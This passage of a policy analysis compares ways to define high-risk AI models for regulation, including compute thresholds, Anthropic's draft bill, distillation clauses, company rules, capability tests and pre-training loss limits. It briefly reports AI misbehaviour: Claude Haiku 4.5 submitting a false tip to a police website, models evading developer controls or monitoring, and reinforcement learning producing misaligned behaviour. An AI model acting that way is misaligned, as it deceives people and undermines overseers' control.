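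The main objection to a lower threshold is the cost to providers of harmless models. Suppose again that 2% of models below the current threshold are dangerous, that full duties cost a harmless model's provider €2 million, and that missing a dangerous model costs €18 million. Applying full duties to 1,000 of these models would waste €1.96 billion on the 980 harmless ones to avoid at most €360 million of harm from the other 20. A lower threshold that triggered only a notification and a €20,000 screening test would cost €20 million and flag about 18 of the 20 dangerous models. The Commission could then designate the flagged models that failed further tests. A lower threshold is therefore much easier to justify for screening than for full duties.

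Even the current threshold will soon cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that each year will add more than the last. The range for 10^26 FLOP is 45 to 148. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, so the median forecast would mean four or five models per person.

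Lawmakers could also let the threshold move automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and found that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year. This keeps the workload stable, but it makes the problem of high-risk models below the threshold worse, because the threshold rises with the largest run. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that.

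A compute threshold that fell as algorithms became more efficient would soon cover university groups. If it started at 10^25 FLOP and fell sixfold a year, it would reach 2.8 × 10^23 after two years, and renting the chips for a run of that size costs about $200,000 at 2024 prices. The threshold would also depend on an estimate of the yearly efficiency gain, which researchers put anywhere from twofold to sixtyfold.

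### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks later said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, and that well-funded companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

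Sacks is right that the threshold will become easier to cross. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, a run of 10^25 FLOP that cost about $7 million in 2024 will cost under $2 million in 2028. But most start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train one of this size. Even Kumar and Manning's highest estimate is 306 models worldwide, and a single company can account for a dozen of them. The hundredfold gap is also doubtful, because some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, less than ten times the proposed threshold.

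Anthropic addresses start-ups in the policy it has promoted since June, which recommends the 10^25 FLOP threshold for large developers. A revenue condition like California's would meet most of Sacks's objection, but it would also exempt a start-up that trained a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The bill would then need some way to designate such a model.

The draft's rule on blocking models drew more criticism. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent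 evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the companies and their models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised revisions. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended a meaningful standard of proof because the government could abuse the power to halt a model, but he accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

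Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue about it afterwards. Cimino had compared the proposal to emergency powers over workplace safety, and Mowshowitz points out that under those powers a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

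For open-weight models, the critics have the better argument. Harm is rarely imminent before release, because nobody outside the company has the model, and a court order cannot recall the copies after release. A government that had to prove imminence could therefore almost never win an order in time for it to help. The bill also would not cover Harrow, which was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

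### Models derived from larger ones

New York's original RAISE Act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Under a rule like this, the regulator has to prove where a model came from, which can be easier than proving what it can do.

The distillation clause would have covered far fewer models than its wording suggests. The teacher model had to be a frontier model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute, so a model distilled from one of Anthropic's more efficient models would not have counted. According to Cooley, the original law also treated a company as a large developer only if it had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, including over $5 million on one frontier model. A small company that distilled a rival's model for $10 million would have had a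 frontier model but none of the large developer's duties. The clause would mainly have covered the cheaper versions that large companies make of their own best models.

Its reach would also have shrunk every year as compute became cheaper. At 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If prices follow the trend above, it will buy about 1.4 × 10^25 in 2026 and twice that in 2028. Harrow would have cost roughly $1 million in 2026, well below the threshold. *s1*, the reasoning model that researchers improved for a few tens of dollars, would also have fallen well below it.

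Lawmakers removed the clause to match California's law, so its removal is little evidence that it was unworkable. Cooley explains that Governor Hochul signed the original law on the understanding that legislators would amend it in 2026, and that the new definition of a frontier model copies California's almost word for word. The amendment also dropped a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

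Distillation is one of several ways to gain capability without adding much to a model's compute total. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, discuss four techniques:

- Fine-tuning an existing model. The EU and the states now count this compute.
- Reusing another model, either its weights or its outputs. The EU counts the compute behind the weights, but for outputs it counts only the compute used to generate them.
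- Expanding a trained model and continuing to train it. The original run should count toward the EU total, because the provider builds on those weights.
- Using more compute when the model runs. No threshold counts this.

Training on another model's outputs is therefore the main gap that a rule on derived models could still close. Adding all the teacher's compute to the student's total would close it completely but cover far too many models, because the web now contains so much chatbot-written text that almost any new language model learns something from a frontier model's outputs. New York limited its clause to students with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher, which would have brought back the comparison of capabilities that a rule about origins is supposed to avoid.

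Distillation is also difficult to prove when the teacher belongs to another developer. The student's training data would show it, but the student's developer holds that data. The teacher's owner may have account logs, as Anthropic did when it accused three Chinese companies, but the owner is usually a competitor of the student's developer. A regulator could require every developer above a modest compute level to declare which models produced its training data, and penalize false declarations. The declarations would identify likely candidates for testing, but the regulator would still need to designate Harrow and other low-compute students of strong teachers.

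### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI, regardless of any single model's compute. The law could cover companies whose yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds a set amount. Similarly, the Federal Reserve supervises large banks as a whole and does not decide which of their loans are dangerous.

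Ball had already criticized compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The article argues that start-ups, universities and Chinese developers short of chips have strong reasons to use compute more efficiently, and that many of their improvements are freely available. These improvements affect a company rule much less, because a company that trains its models more efficiently usually spends the savings on more research.

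The state laws are only partly company-based, because their revenue test matters only for a company that also has a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company with $10 billion in revenue and several leading models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, would have no duties under them. This could plausibly happen, since Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. A company rule would cover such a company from the start.

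A company rule can also require security and risk assessments for models that a company keeps for its own research, which the AI Act generally doesn't cover. It applies to every successor and small variant at once, so regulators don't have to designate each one. When Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website, a regulator with authority over the whole company could have demanded the logs without first deciding whether Haiku was dangerous enough to designate.

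The regulator only has to show that a company's spending or revenue exceeds the threshold, largely from the company's accounts, and the company can dispute the figures. Disagreements would be about which subsidiaries belong to the group and what counts as AI research. A car maker might spend a billion dollars a year on driving software that could not help anyone build a weapon, so the definition of AI research would need to exclude that spending.

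The obvious weakness of a company rule is that a small company can train a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues made this point to California, citing DeepSeek. Harrow's provider spends too little to qualify under any sensible threshold, and lowering the threshold to catch it would bring in thousands of firms that pose no unusual risk. The rule would also be hard to apply to foreign developers that publish weights but have no accounts or offices in the country. A regulator with a company rule would therefore still need designation, but mostly for small firms and open-weight models, so it would have a much shorter list to watch.

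### Capability triggers

A legislature could define high-risk models in law by their dangerous capabilities instead of by compute. For example, any model that passed a named hacking test would face stricter duties regardless of its size. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 already takes this approach for cyber capabilities, though the measures that follow are voluntary.

A fixed trigger would remove the hardest legal question in Harrow's case. The Commission would not need to argue about whether hacking skill alone makes a model equivalent to the most advanced ones, or which models to compare it with. It would only have to show that Harrow had reached the required score under the required conditions. The provider could still argue that the model had memorized the answers, but a finding that Harrow is average at chemistry would be irrelevant. A trigger for biological design ability could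 also cover genome models, which the EU's general-purpose definition probably leaves out.

The law would still have to specify who runs the tests. If every developer must test, the developers of thousands of harmless models bear the cost, and a developer that puts little effort into elicitation gets a reassuringly low score. If the regulator tests, it has to choose which models to examine. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. It responds to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had asked whether the law should consider a system's actual risks regardless of what it cost to train. Both positions can be right, because measuring risk directly is better once a regulator has a model to test, and compute is an easy way to decide which models to test.

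A capability trigger can replace designation only for models that someone has tested. It would make decisions about those models faster and more predictable, but it would not identify an untested model such as Harrow.

### Limits on pre-training loss

A newer proposal replaces compute with a measure of how well a model learned in pre-training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pre-training figures and argued that AI developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity comes from the pre-training loss:

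L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i), and perplexity = e^L

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass shared limits until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a set milestone. The limits are meant to pace the strongest models. A regulator could adapt the idea by choosing a higher loss and applying stricter duties to any model whose loss fell below it.

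For small models, loss has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pre-training methods, which lower the loss a developer gets from the same compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. If a developer publishes the weights of its base model, anyone can measure the loss without the developer's help, and a regulator could do so in an afternoon using private text.

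However, a regulator would first have to make loss comparable across models. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 2,000. Their losses per token would be 0.92 and 0.60. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same result.

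Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal in December but objected to using loss alone. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news article, lists three problems that Kaplan raised:

- Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through.
- Developers can make the number worse without weakening the model, for example by changing how they train it.
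- A limit on pre-training alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior.

Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the time gained from a limit to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

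Gaming is a serious objection to using perplexity as a legal trigger. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. Cutting compute weakens a model, but a developer may be able to worsen a model's loss score without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues still consider a perplexity limit good, though worse than other ways of pacing AI.

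A fixed loss limit would also become outdated, because newer models can be more capable at the same loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same loss. Over time, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). This figure may not hold for closed models.

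Ho and colleagues' model of algorithmic efficiency gives a comparable figure for a fixed compute threshold. If methods improve g-fold a year and the compute behind the best models grows c-fold, the share of progress that continues at fixed compute is

ln g / (ln g + ln c)

With g at 6 and c at 4.5, this is 54%. Both estimates are rough, and they cover different models and years, but they provide no evidence that a loss limit would last longer than a compute threshold.

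Timing is also a problem. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would have needed about 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate but would need about seven weeks at the later one, which is too little time for any regulator to notice the change and write a rule.

Z.ai's recent models show why pre-training loss can't replace designation for small models. GLM-5.3 is far better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws, yet their pre-training loss is identical because they share a base model. Harrow's loss would probably look unremarkable, since it is average in most subjects and learned to hack largely from later training.

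### Which models each rule would catch

The table shows how the rules apply to Harrow, to a model that a large company distilled from its own flagship for $7 million in compute, and to the genome model Evo 2. It assumes that the flagship met New York's original definition of a frontier model.

| Rule | Harrow | Large company's distilled model | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold lowered to 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Probably not, because it is not general-purpose |
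| New York's deleted distillation clause | No, because it cost too little | Yes | No |
| Company spending rule | No | Yes | Probably not, because a nonprofit institute led the project |
| Pre-training loss trigger | Probably not | Only if its pre-training was strong | No, because loss on text does not measure it |
| Hacking-test trigger | Yes, if someone tests it with a scaffold | Only if it passes the test | No |

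The large company's model is the easiest to cover, and regulators already know its developer. No rule in the table covers Evo 2, and the EU probably could not designate it either, so imposing stricter duties on genome models would require changing the law's definition or setting a separate threshold for biological models. For Harrow, a lower threshold would work if it triggered only a declaration and a hacking test with public tools. The Commission could then use the results to decide whether to designate it.
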